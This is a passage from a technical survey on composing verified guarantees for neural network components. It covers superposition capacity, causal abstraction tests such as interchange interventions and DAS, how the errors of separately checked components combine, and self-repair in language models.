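Capacity figures also depend on the margin that the reads need. Li and colleagues describe a code that stores any *k* active features in 2*k* numbers. If features 3 and 5 are active, the code stores all but the leading coefficient of (*y* − 3)²(*y* − 5)². This polynomial is zero at 3 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number, so a weighted sum of the coefficients shows whether a given feature is active. But with 20 active features numbered up to 10,000, a coefficient can be as large as 10¹⁶⁰. Leakage that is tiny relative to the stored numbers would make the reads useless, so this code can't support guarantees for modules that interfere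 with each other even slightly.

### When the actual stream equals the ideal one

Li and colleagues prove a composition theorem for threshold gates in which the errors don't grow with depth. Many gates read from and write to one shared stream. Each input and each gate has its own random direction, and a gate adds its direction to the stream once if its output is 1. Each gate compares a weighted sum of a bounded number of earlier values with a threshold, and the correct sum is at least a fixed margin away from the threshold. The circuit and the input are chosen independently of the directions.

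The ideal stream before a layer is the one that would result if every earlier gate had produced the correct output. If no gate would misread its ideal stream, the actual and ideal streams are equal before every read. The proof is by induction on depth. If a layer reads the ideal stream, its outputs are correct, so the next layer reads the ideal stream too.

To use this theorem, a prover bounds each gate's chance of misreading the ideal stream and adds up these chances, without tracking errors from layer to layer. The sum bounds the probability that anything goes wrong, even if the gates' errors are related. The Lipschitz bound is no use here because an arbitrarily small change can switch a threshold gate from 0 to 1, so the gate has no finite *L*. The theorem works because correct reads stay away from the threshold.

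Deeper networks still need more dimensions. Let *Q* be the total number of reads and *K* the largest number of active directions in the stream before any read. For gates that each read one feature and compare it with 0.5, slightly more than 8*K* ln *Q* dimensions are sufficient. Suppose 20 input features are active, and each of 48 layers has 10,000 gates and writes 20 new active features. If nothing is erased from the stream, *K* reaches 960 before the last layer, and the formula gives about 100,000 dimensions. If a fixed schedule erased each layer's features as soon as the next layer had read them, *K* would stay at 20 and about 2,100 dimensions would be enough. These figures show only how the requirement scales, because the theorem assumes that *K* and *Q* are large and that ln *Q* is much smaller than the number of active inputs, and 20 inputs are too few to meet these assumptions.

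### How far trained networks meet the assumptions

All three groups of authors study values that are exactly 0 or 1. Features in a trained network may have many strengths, and strong ones cause disproportionate cross-talk. If active feature *j* has strength $x_j$, the standard deviation on a random read becomes

$$\sqrt{(x_1^2+\dots+x_s^2)/d},$$

so one feature of strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of strength 1. The models also need sparsity, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

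Some evidence suggests that trained networks remove small errors. As weak evidence for error correction, Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output until the vector left a surrounding plateau. However, the experiments tested only some activations, whereas the composition theorem needs a margin at every gate. For computation in superposition, Adler and Shavit report that a later study found their technique of separate output channels in small networks trained in the usual way. Neither finding shows that the modules of a large language model restore their inputs to exact values.

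The assumption that directions are random and unrelated to the active features is harder to defend. Training sets the directions, and ordinary text determines which features occur together. Training may have separated features that often occur together, which would reduce cross-talk, or given related features similar directions, which would increase it. Li and colleagues leave learned and correlated directions as an open problem for their reliability results. A prover who has the weights and a list of features can compute the overlaps directly instead of assuming a distribution. But none of the three models includes attention or normalisation, so those calculations would still need the additional bounds on attention scores and on the length of the stream vector.

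The list has to contain the features that modules read. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights represents "both are present" for every pair of its inputs. A researcher could therefore detect such a combination in a trained network even if no later module uses it. Only cross-talk along the modules' read directions matters for a guarantee.

A complete list of features may be out of reach for now. Adler and Shavit cite a study in which researchers extracted about 12 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short. Each missing feature adds to the cross-talk when it is active, but a bound that sums over only the known features omits it. A sound bound has to cover the missing features' cross-talk too, and without knowing its structure, the prover can only assume that all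 of it points in the most harmful direction.

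## Can swapping activations between inputs specify an interface?

Without a complete list of features, a prover can still use patching to test, one quantity at a time, whether the network stores it in a particular part of the stream and whether later modules use it as expected. Researchers write a simple model of the computation, change a value in it, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the two outputs. If such changes always have matching effects, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

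### Swapping one value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits *a*, *b* and *c*. The network might first compute *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*. In this simple model, the input (1, 2, 3) gives *S* = 3 and the output 6, while (4, 5, 6) gives *S* = 9. If we run the model on (1, 2, 3) but set *S* to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

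The matching change to the network is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at the place where we think it stores *S*.
2. Run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the activation at that place with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether it outputs 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that later modules do not use the activation, and an output of 15 that it carries *c* as well as *S*.

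Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of base and source inputs. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, few enough to check them all. This test is stricter than training a probe, a small model that reads a quantity off the activations, because a probe can find a quantity that no later module uses, while swapping an unused quantity doesn't change the output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that match. For a set *D* of pairs with base *x* and source *x*′,

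$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf 1\bigl[N_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)=S(x')+c(x)\bigr],$$

where $N_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output after the swap, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

### Finding the subspace that carries the sum

In a residual stream, *S* may have no coordinate of its own. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and holds (*S* + *c*, *S* − *c*), and the network outputs the first coordinate. The base input gives (6, 0), so *S* and *c* are both 3. The source gives (15, 3), so *S* is 9. Swapping only *S* would make the output 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first coordinate makes it 15, and swapping the second leaves it at 6. Neither swap isolates *S*, because the stream contains it along the diagonal direction.

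To swap along a subspace, let the columns of a matrix *U* be orthogonal directions of length 1 that span it. If *h* is the base's stream vector and *h*′ the source's, the swapped vector is

$$\tilde h = h + U\,U^{\top}(h'-h).$$

This replaces the part of *h* inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. For the diagonal, *U* has the single column $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the formula gives (12, 6). The network then outputs the expected 12.

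Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds *U* by gradient descent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used it to replace earlier searches through alignments that researchers picked by hand. DAS freezes the network's weights, swaps activations along the current subspace for many input pairs, and adjusts *U* until the network's outputs agree with the simple model's. Researchers then measure the IIA on held-out pairs. If the simple model has several variables, each gets a separate subspace of one rotated space.

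The researcher has to choose the place in the network and the dimension of the subspace. Trying every dimension for a vector of 1,024 numbers could take 1,024 searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that also learns the dimension.

### The swap as a contract

Suppose all million pairs pass. Write *v* for the part of the stream inside the subspace and *r* for the rest. Let $V_s$ contain every *v* that arises from an input with *a* + *b* = *s*, and let $R_t$ contain every *r* that arises from an input with *c* = *t*. The swaps then prove a contract for the modules that use *S*:

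$$v\in V_s\ \text{ and }\ r\in R_t\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{output}=s+t.$$

This reading follows from the definition of the swap, although Geiger and colleagues don't put it this way. The modules that compute *S* have a matching guarantee that, on any tested input with *a* + *b* = *s*, they put a member of $V_s$ into the subspace. This guarantee holds by the definition of $V_s$. The consumer may treat all members of $V_s$ alike, so it doesn't matter whether 9 came from 4 + 5 or from 2 + 7.

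A contract based on swaps covers only values that the tested inputs produced. Suppose the subspace always holds a sum that is exactly a whole number. A consumer that rounds what it reads to the nearest whole number would pass every swap, and so would one that outputs 0 for anything other than a whole number. If an unrelated module then leaks −0.1 into the subspace, the first consumer still works but the second fails. To set a leakage bound, we need to know how far each value can shift before the consumer fails, and swaps don't measure that.

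The rest of the stream must also come from a tested input. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, show why with a planted fault. Their simple model has an input, an intermediate value *m* and an output equal to *m*. The actual system also has two variables, *p* and *q*, and its output is "*m*, or exactly one of *p* and *q*". As long as *p* and *q* are equal, they have no effect. IIA did not detect the fault, because swapping *m* never makes *p* and *q* differ. The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, also adds random noise to the variables that the simple model leaves out, and it did detect the fault.

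In the password example, we would copy the component along *u* from a text with a password into a text without one, just after the head writes. The network should then block the answer. If the unrelated module writes −0.7 along *u* for some texts without a password, swaps into those texts can fail and reveal the interference, but only if the test set includes them.

A swap can fail even if the network works perfectly on every real input. The swapped vector combines parts of two inputs' activations, and perhaps no single input produces it. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes DAS as assuming that a rotation can separate activations into parts whose values we can exchange without affecting other information, but a network can work without meeting that assumption.

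### Levels stacked on top of each other

A system can have several descriptions, each simpler than the last. Méloux and colleagues use the 6502, an early microprocessor, as one of their benchmarks and describe it at the levels of transistors, logic gates and instructions. For a neural network, the levels might be the weights, a detailed program and a short summary of that program.

The causal abstraction error between two levels is the average difference between their outputs after matching random interventions. If both levels are deterministic and we measure the difference by total variation distance, it is just the share of interventions for which the outputs disagree. Méloux and colleagues prove that for levels *A*, *B* and *C*, from the most detailed to the simplest,

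$$E(A,C)\;\le\;E(A,B)+E(B,C).$$

If the program disagrees with the network on 2% of interventions, and the summary disagrees with the program on 3%, then the summary disagrees with the network on at most 5%. In the deterministic case, this is because whenever the summary disagrees with the network, the summary disagrees with the program, the program disagrees with the network, or both. If the program always agrees with the network, the summary disagrees with the network exactly as often as it disagrees with the program.

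Under the proof's compatibility condition, the interventions used to compare *A* with *B*, once translated into interventions on *B*, must have the same distribution as those used to compare *B* with *C*. Suppose instead that *B* matches *A* perfectly, *C* disagrees with *B* on 1% of uniformly drawn interventions, and every intervention on *A* translates into one from that 1%. Then *C* disagrees with *A* every time. When interventions are translated from *C* down to *A*, translating through *B* must also give the same distribution of interventions on *A* as translating directly. Uniform sampling meets the condition if each intervention at a simpler level corresponds to the same number of interventions at the more detailed level.

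### Variables swapped together

The inequality for levels compares several descriptions of one whole system, but an assume-guarantee proof has to combine several variables within one description. Two alignments that each pass when tested separately can fail when tested together.

The following network is constructed to show this. It stores *S* in one subspace and *c* in another, and keeps a backup copy of each elsewhere in the stream, which we call *S*\* and *c*\*. Its output is

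$$S+c+(S-S^*)(c-c^*).$$

In an ordinary run, both copies agree with the originals, so the product is zero and the output is correct. If we swap only *S* from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), *c* still equals its copy and the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is correct. If we swap only *c*, the output is 3 + 6 = 9, also correct. Each alignment has an IIA of 1 when tested alone. If we swap both, the output should be 15, but it is 9 + 6 + (9 − 3)(6 − 3) = 33.

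The failure depends on the backup copies. If the output depended only on the two subspaces, the base input would not matter once we had swapped both. Taking *S* from *x*′ and *c* from *x*″ would then give the same output as swapping *S* from *x*′ into the base *x*″, which the single swaps already cover. So in this two-variable case, the prover can either test joint swaps or show that the rest of the stream has no effect on the output.

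Joint tests require many runs. Checking every combination of a base and two sources in the digit example takes a billion. With *k* variables there are $2^k-1$ sets of variables to swap, which is over a billion for *k* = 30. In practice, researchers sample interventions rather than test them all. Méloux and colleagues sample interventions on several variables at once because tests of single variables miss interactions.

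Joint swaps can also go wrong if DAS learned the subspaces separately and they overlap. Suppose one variable lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and the base's stream is (0, 0). The first swap sets the component along (1, 0) to 1. The second sets the component along (0.6, 0.8) to 0, which changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The first variable is now 0.64 instead of 1. Learning all the subspaces within one rotation avoids this by making them orthogonal, but it rules out superposition.

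### A match for every component

Causal abstraction usually compares whole models by their outputs after an intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger, component-level relation, which also requires every mechanism in the simple model to match a particular arrangement of low-level components.

Let *τ* translate the network's state into the simple model's variables. If $C_i$ is a mechanism of the simple model and $F_i$ the matching part of the network, the condition is

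$$C_i(\tau(h))=\tau(F_i(h)).$$

We get the same answer whether we translate first and then run the mechanism, or run the network and then translate. Components that satisfy this equation combine:

$$C_2(C_1(\tau(h)))=C_2(\tau(F_1(h)))=\tau(F_2(F_1(h))).$$

This is the sequential rule with an equation in place of the middle statement. The equation also contains a frame condition. Its left side depends only on *τ*(*h*), so anything in the stream that *τ* discards can't affect the translated result. In the network with backup copies, *τ* would keep *S* and *c* and discard the copies, so the equation would fail for stream vectors in which the copies differ from the originals.

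Lorenz and Tull prove which of the usual abstractions extend to this stronger kind, based on how each one groups the low-level variables. They leave open how often typical abstractions extend this way. Their condition requires an exact match, so a trained network that only approximately matches its description needs further rules, such as axioms about a map from the network's states to the description's states and a map back.

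### Different algorithms with the same score

Two programs are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however they compute it. Ordinary testing can't distinguish such programs. Swapping activations reveals more because it also shows what happens when an intermediate value changes, but different algorithms can still pass the same swap test.

Our first example is a case of this. A network that starts by adding *b* and *c* would store 5 for the base and 11 for the source. After the swap it would output 1 + 11 = 12, as would networks that start with *a* + *b* or *a* + *c*. The swap can't distinguish the three because *a*, *b* and *c* all increase by 3 between the base and the source. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the *b* + *c* network would output 15 and the *a* + *b* network would output 12. Over all million pairs, the *b* + *c* network would match the *a* + *b*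 model only 6.7% of the time, so the full test rules it out.

Even the full test misses some other differences. In another case from Méloux and colleagues, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and outputs *m* + 3. A wrong description has *m* = 3*x* and the output 2*m*/3 + 3. Swapping in *m* from an input with *x* = 5 gives 13 in both, and IIA can't distinguish them because it compares only the final outputs. The two descriptions differ only in the units of *m*. The difference is harmless for the consumer in this system, but a contract with a second module that reads *m* as 3*x* would be wrong.

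IIA detected only two of the six faults that Méloux and colleagues planted, and which two it detected depends partly on how they implemented it. One of the two affects only a value that no input produces, so swaps between real inputs shouldn't reveal it. One fault that IIA missed is a wrong arrow between an intermediate value and the output, which swapping that value should reveal. Under the definition above, IIA would therefore detect the second of these faults instead of the first, and the count would still be two.

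### When the map is too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps between the stream and the simple model's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, essentially any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their theorem assumes that

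- the set of possible inputs is countable,
- different inputs always give different activations at every layer,
- some activation at every layer leads to each possible output,
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables, and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs from their activations and send each swapped state to an activation that happens to make the network produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

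Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task.

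One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest of these models, the linear map's IIA rose during training as the model got better at the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they can't justify that intuition formally. A linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

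The residual stream gives a separate reason to prefer linear maps, since every module starts by multiplying the normalised stream by a matrix. In that first step, a module can read a quantity that lies along a few directions. But a module can also read many directions and combine them nonlinearly, so this doesn't prove that all interfaces are linear.

A second response is to test on inputs unlike the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's IIA was low. A contract about names in general would have to pass that test.

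### How many swaps are enough?

We can check every pair of inputs when each is three digits, but we have to sample when they are texts. If a description is wrong for a fraction *p* of swaps, we need to sample about 3/*p* swaps at random for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A fault that affects one swap in a million requires about three million samples.

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on small transformers that rank the numbers in a list. They used a false description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of swaps needed to detect the error grew in proportion to its rarity. That number did not depend on the network's depth or width, so testing large models need not take more swaps, although each swap takes more compute.

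The result is measured on sampled pairs, so it holds only for the distribution they were drawn from. A high average IIA therefore gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the text. A verifier could instead try to prove a bound that holds over a continuous set of patched values.

### A logical specification tested on trained transformers

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, start from a program in a small logical language. Theory shows that a two-layer transformer can run the program, but not that training will produce a transformer that does. The task is to add 1 to a binary number. For each bit of the answer, the program

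1. copies the corresponding bit of the input,
2. computes a carry, which is 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and
3. outputs 1 if exactly one of the input bit and the carry is 1 (an operation called XOR).

For 0111, the carry into the leading bit is 1 and the bit itself is 0, so the leading bit of the answer is 1. The full answer is 1000.

Lu and colleagues turn the program into a causal model with these three variables and use DAS to look for each one along a single direction of the residual stream. Their transformer has two layers, 128 dimensions and about 400,000 parameters. It got every answer in the test set right for 16-bit numbers. The table gives the IIA at four places in the stream.

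| Place in the stream | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention block | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the first MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After the second attention block | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After the second MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The input bit scores highest after an attention block and the other two variables score highest after an MLP, as the program predicts. For an untrained network, the scores were about chance (0.5). A probe could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probe's direction gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. These results are good evidence that DAS found directions the network uses. During training, the scores rose from near chance to about 0.95 as the network began to answer unseen examples correctly.

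The table is less encouraging for a contract between modules, because a single-direction contract is weakest where the second MLP reads the stream. This MLP, which computes the output bit in this account, reads just after the second attention block, where the input bit scores only 0.72 and the carry 0.69. Lu and colleagues argue that the residual stream preserves the carry until the end, but preservation alone doesn't explain why the carry's score falls to 0.69 before rising to 0.92. The second MLP may read the two values along several directions, or in a form the program doesn't describe.

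One of the controls is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues replaced XOR with AND in the specification. The output bit's score fell to 0.52, as it should, but the input bit's score stayed at 0.98. They explain that only the output rule had changed, and conclude that the test checks each variable independently. But by their formula, the score compares final outputs. If we swap in an input bit of 1 while the carry is 0, XOR gives 1 and AND gives 0, so a network that follows XOR should fail that swap. They may have calculated this score differently from the formula.

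Lu and colleagues call the specification verified when all three variables score above 0.95. A proof would allow no failures, whereas a score of 0.96 means that the contract failed in 4% of the tested swaps. They also swapped one variable at a time, so the scores don't show whether the input bit and the carry can be replaced together. An exhaustive joint test would be feasible for 8-bit numbers, because the 256 inputs give about 17 million combinations of a base and two sources for each bit of the answer. The directions they found would fail the exact contract even without a joint test, because single swaps at that length score only 0.98 to 0.99.

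## How do the errors of separately checked components combine?

Lu and colleagues tested each variable of their addition program separately. High scores for individual steps don't show how often the whole program agrees with the network, because a step that is usually right on correct input may receive a wrong input from the step before it. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) measure both the errors a step makes on correct input and the errors caused by wrong input from earlier steps.

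### Four comparisons

Palumbo and colleagues split a network into components that run one after another, and describe each component with one step of a readable program. The map $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component *i* into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Interchange interventions don't need a map like $\gamma_i$, because they insert activations from another run of the network.

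Let $a_i$ be the symbols that $\alpha_i$ gives for the network's activations after component *i*. Let $h_i$ be the program's step *i*, and let $s_i$ be the program's own state after *i* steps, starting from $s_0=a_0$. Finally, let *N*(*x*) be the network's answer on input *x*, and $N_{>i}$ the part of the network after component *i*. There are four conditions to test:

| | Step *i* gets the network's true state | The program runs from the input |
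|---|---|---|
| Compare the symbols | Component equivalence: $h_i(a_{i-1})=a_i$ | Prefix equivalence: $s_i=a_i$ |
| Insert the result into the network and compare the answers | Component replaceability: $N_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(a_{i-1})))=N(x)$ | Prefix replaceability: $N_{>i}(\gamma_i(s_i))=N(x)$ |

Palumbo and colleagues call these conditions axioms. Each must hold at every component with probability at least 1 − *ε* over some distribution of inputs. They estimate *ε* by counting failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. In the first row of the table, the failure rates are the component error and the prefix error.

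The first two axioms depend on when two sets of symbols count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues studied a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. When they rounded the program's intermediate values to one decimal place, its second step failed on every test input. When they instead treated two states as equal if the difference had no effect on the rest of the program or of the network, the step never failed. The second rule is reasonable for predicting the answer, but it checks less of the network's internal computation.

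### From component error to prefix error

Suppose every component error is at most *e*. If the program agrees with the network before step *i*, and step *i* is right on the network's true state, then

$$s_i=h_i(s_{i-1})=h_i(a_{i-1})=a_i,$$

so the program still agrees after step *i*. It can disagree only if it already disagreed before or if step *i* fails on the true state. If $P_i$ is the prefix error after *i* steps, then $P_i\le P_{i-1}+e$. Since $P_0=0$, it follows that

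$$P_i\le i\,e.$$

This is the sequential rule with a failure probability attached to each triple. For *e* = 0.01 and 48 components, the prefix error may be as high as 48%, so the bound guarantees only 52% agreement, and with 100 components it guarantees nothing. If a step's failures are independent of whether the program has already gone wrong, the guarantee improves to $0.99^{48}$, or about 62%, for 48 components.

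The prefix error can reach 48% if each step fails on a different 1% of texts and no later step corrects the mistake. If all 48 steps fail on the same 1% of texts, the prefix error is at most 1%. A prover who tests all components on the same texts can therefore get a tighter bound than the sum of the separate error rates by counting the texts on which at least one step fails.

Testing all components on the same sample requires far fewer texts. Suppose we want 95% confidence that a program with 48 steps agrees with the network on at least 99% of texts. If separate teams test the components on separate samples, each component's error must be below about 0.02%, and all 48 estimates must hold at once. Each team then needs about 33,000 texts without a failure. If the teams share one sample, they need only about 300 texts on which no component fails, the same number as a direct test of the whole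 program requires.

Component errors don't carry over to a modified network, because they measure how often a step fails on the states the original network produces. If we retrain component 10, component 11 receives different activations, and its old error rate may no longer apply. A triple that holds for every stream vector satisfying its assumption still applies, as long as the retrained component still meets that assumption.

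### Why replaceability has no such bound

The same argument fails for component replaceability, because the network can give the right answer even after we insert a wrong intermediate value. In a constructed example, the input is a positive number *x*. The network's first component passes *x* on, and the second squares it. A wrong program's first step outputs −*x*, and its second step multiplies its input by that input's absolute value. Both maps leave numbers unchanged.

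If we replace only the first component, the network squares −*x* and gives *x*², which is correct. If we replace only the second, it receives *x* and also gives *x*². Both replacements pass without error, but the whole program, with both components replaced, outputs −*x*² on every input. A component equivalence test would have caught the error in the first replacement, because the network holds *x* at that point, not −*x*.

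Palumbo and colleagues derive the linear bound for replaceability only by also assuming that every component of the network is invertible and that $\gamma_i$ exactly reverses $\alpha_i$. An unchanged answer then implies that the inserted state was the same as the network's own, so the earlier proof applies. Squaring isn't invertible, because *x* and −*x* have the same square. A transformer that outputs the highest-scoring token isn't invertible either, because many different activations lead to the same token. Exactly reversing $\alpha_i$ is just as hard when $\alpha_i$ maps real-valued vectors to a limited number of symbols.

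### A transformer that checks logic formulas

Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x*₀ or not *x*₁", each with two variables that may be negated. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, so each has at most 32 possible assignments. The network has two layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and it classifies 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

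They describe the network as a program with three steps:

1. The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, attention goes mainly to the clause's two variables. The program outputs the list of ten clauses.
2. The second layer, up to the hidden neurons of its MLP, evaluates the formula. Only 34 of the 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The program outputs 34 values, each true or false, that predict which neurons are active.
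3. The rest of the network combines these values. The program answers "satisfiable" if at least one of them is true, which is a logical OR.

The second step has two versions. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses small decision trees, so a satisfying assignment can also turn a neuron off.

To study how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues made the program's first step replace each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The table gives the results for the detailed version.

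| Step | Component error | Prefix error | Component error after damage | Prefix error after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | 0.0000374 | 0.0000374 | 0.0942 | 0.0955 |
| Evaluate | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.212 |
| OR | 0.00433 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 | 0.0315 |

Before the damage, the first step matched the network on every test formula, so 0.0000374 is only the upper end of the interval. After the damage, about 9.6% of formulas contain at least one random clause, because each formula has ten chances to get one. The component errors of the other two steps stay the same because their tests use the network's true state rather than the damaged output. Only the prefix errors show that the damage reaches the final answer, where the error rises from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

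Replacing the first layer with the undamaged first step changed the network's answer on up to 4.2% of formulas, so correct symbols alone don't make a complete interface. The map $\gamma_1$ inserts one standard vector for each clause and average vectors at the other positions, and the second layer evidently uses some of the information these vectors leave out.

The map $\gamma_2$ has to do more than reverse $\alpha_2$. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but $\gamma_2$ sets active neurons to 2. When Palumbo and colleagues used 0.5 instead of 2, replacing the first two components changed about 25% of the answers with the detailed version and 13.5% with the simple one. A contract for these neurons would have to specify how strongly they fire.

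### Errors that later steps remove

Adding up the component errors bounds the final prefix error at 0.186 for the undamaged program and 0.28 for the damaged one. The measured errors are about fifteen and nine times smaller, respectively, because the last step is an OR. A formula counts as an error in the second step if any of the 34 values is wrong, but the wrong value doesn't affect the answer if the network and the program agree that some other neuron is active.

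The simple version benefits even more. Its second step has a component error of 0.309, much higher than the detailed version's 0.182, yet its final prefix error is only 0.0029. This is lower than the OR's component error of 0.00433, so the OR is wrong less often with the program's predicted values than with the network's true ones. One likely reason is that the network sometimes reaches "satisfiable" by adding several moderate activations. If each is below 0.5, the OR misses them, but the program may still classify the formula as satisfiable.

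Other final steps would be more sensitive to errors. For example, if the last step checked whether an odd number of the 34 values were true, a single wrong value would always change the result.

When a later step removes errors, a prover can use a weaker middle statement. For the OR, it is enough that the predicted list contains a true value exactly when the network's list does, even if some of the 34 predictions don't match the network. If we count only violations of this condition as errors, the second step's error can be much smaller than 0.182, and the same proof gives a better bound. Palumbo and colleagues don't calculate this version. The weaker statement would be enough for a contract with the OR, but not for one with a module that reads a particular neuron.

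### Redundant heads hide each other's errors

So far, the components have run one after another, but attention heads in the same layer run side by side, and two of them may do the same job. In the password example, suppose two heads each write 1 along *u*, the MLP's threshold is still 0.5, and each head is wrongly described as writing nothing. If we replace either head with its description, the other still writes 1 and the network blocks the answer, so both descriptions pass component replaceability perfectly. If we replace both heads, the component along *u* is 0 and the network reveals the password.

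Comparing each head's output with its description would reveal the mistake, unless $\alpha$ is also wrong and translates every output as "nothing". Tests that check only the final answer need to replace both heads at once to reveal it. Palumbo and colleagues consider merging redundant heads into one component, but then we can't check the heads separately. They also propose a preliminary axiom that covers every set of replacements.

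As with joint swaps, there are too many sets to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Testing only pairs would take 10,296 replacements, but it could still miss errors that are masked when three heads perform the same function. Palumbo and colleagues say their axiom can't be evaluated efficiently in its current form, and leave a final version to future work.

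A published description may also be too vague to test. Palumbo and colleagues sketch how their axioms would apply to a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They did not carry out the evaluation, partly because the original description of the circuit doesn't specify how the network combines the outputs of attention heads with the same function.

### Self-repair in language models

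The same circuit provided the first known example of self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). Self-repair means that when researchers remove one component, later components change their output and partly make up for the loss. A redundant head may therefore contribute little until another head fails.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This shows that the sum of separate effects on the output is not a safe bound on the combined effect in a real language model, although removing a head differs from replacing it with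 an interpretation.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on text like the models' training data. They compared how much a head directly raises the correct next token's score with how much that score falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the replacement.

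Normalisation caused a substantial part of the self-repair, possibly 30%. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream vector, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. This can happen even if no head or MLP runs afterwards. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single clear explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the "repair" seen after a component is removed is already present before the removal. Suppose a head writes 1 along the answer's direction and a later neuron writes −0.6 times what it reads there, leaving 0.4. If we remove the head, both writes disappear and the total falls by only 0.4. The total would fall by the same amount, from 1 to 0.6, if the neuron were instead a backup that writes nothing while the head is present and 0.6 once it is gone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes extreme versions of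 these two patterns in a toy model and calls them erasure and self-repair. Full removal can't distinguish them, but partial removal can, because the erasing neuron's response is proportional to the signal and the backup's is not.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their values on a true statement towards their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how the contributions of later units changed. Of the 81 later units, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three settings also predicted the responses at two intermediate settings reasonably well. Normalisation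 explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment.

If this account is right, a relational contract can cover self-repair without a special case. "This neuron writes −0.6 times what it reads" describes the neuron both before and after the head is removed, while an interval that covers only its output in the intact network does not. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose later units whose weights relate to words for truth or falsehood. Their lines describe average responses, not bounds, and the response levels off beyond the normal range of activations.

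Layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly cancelled each other's writes in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. The average cosine between their writes was about −0.2. When the researchers removed one layer's write from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction, especially early in the network. The next layer almost completely cancels some directions and strengthens others. A guarantee about what one layer writes may therefore no longer hold one layer later. The researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

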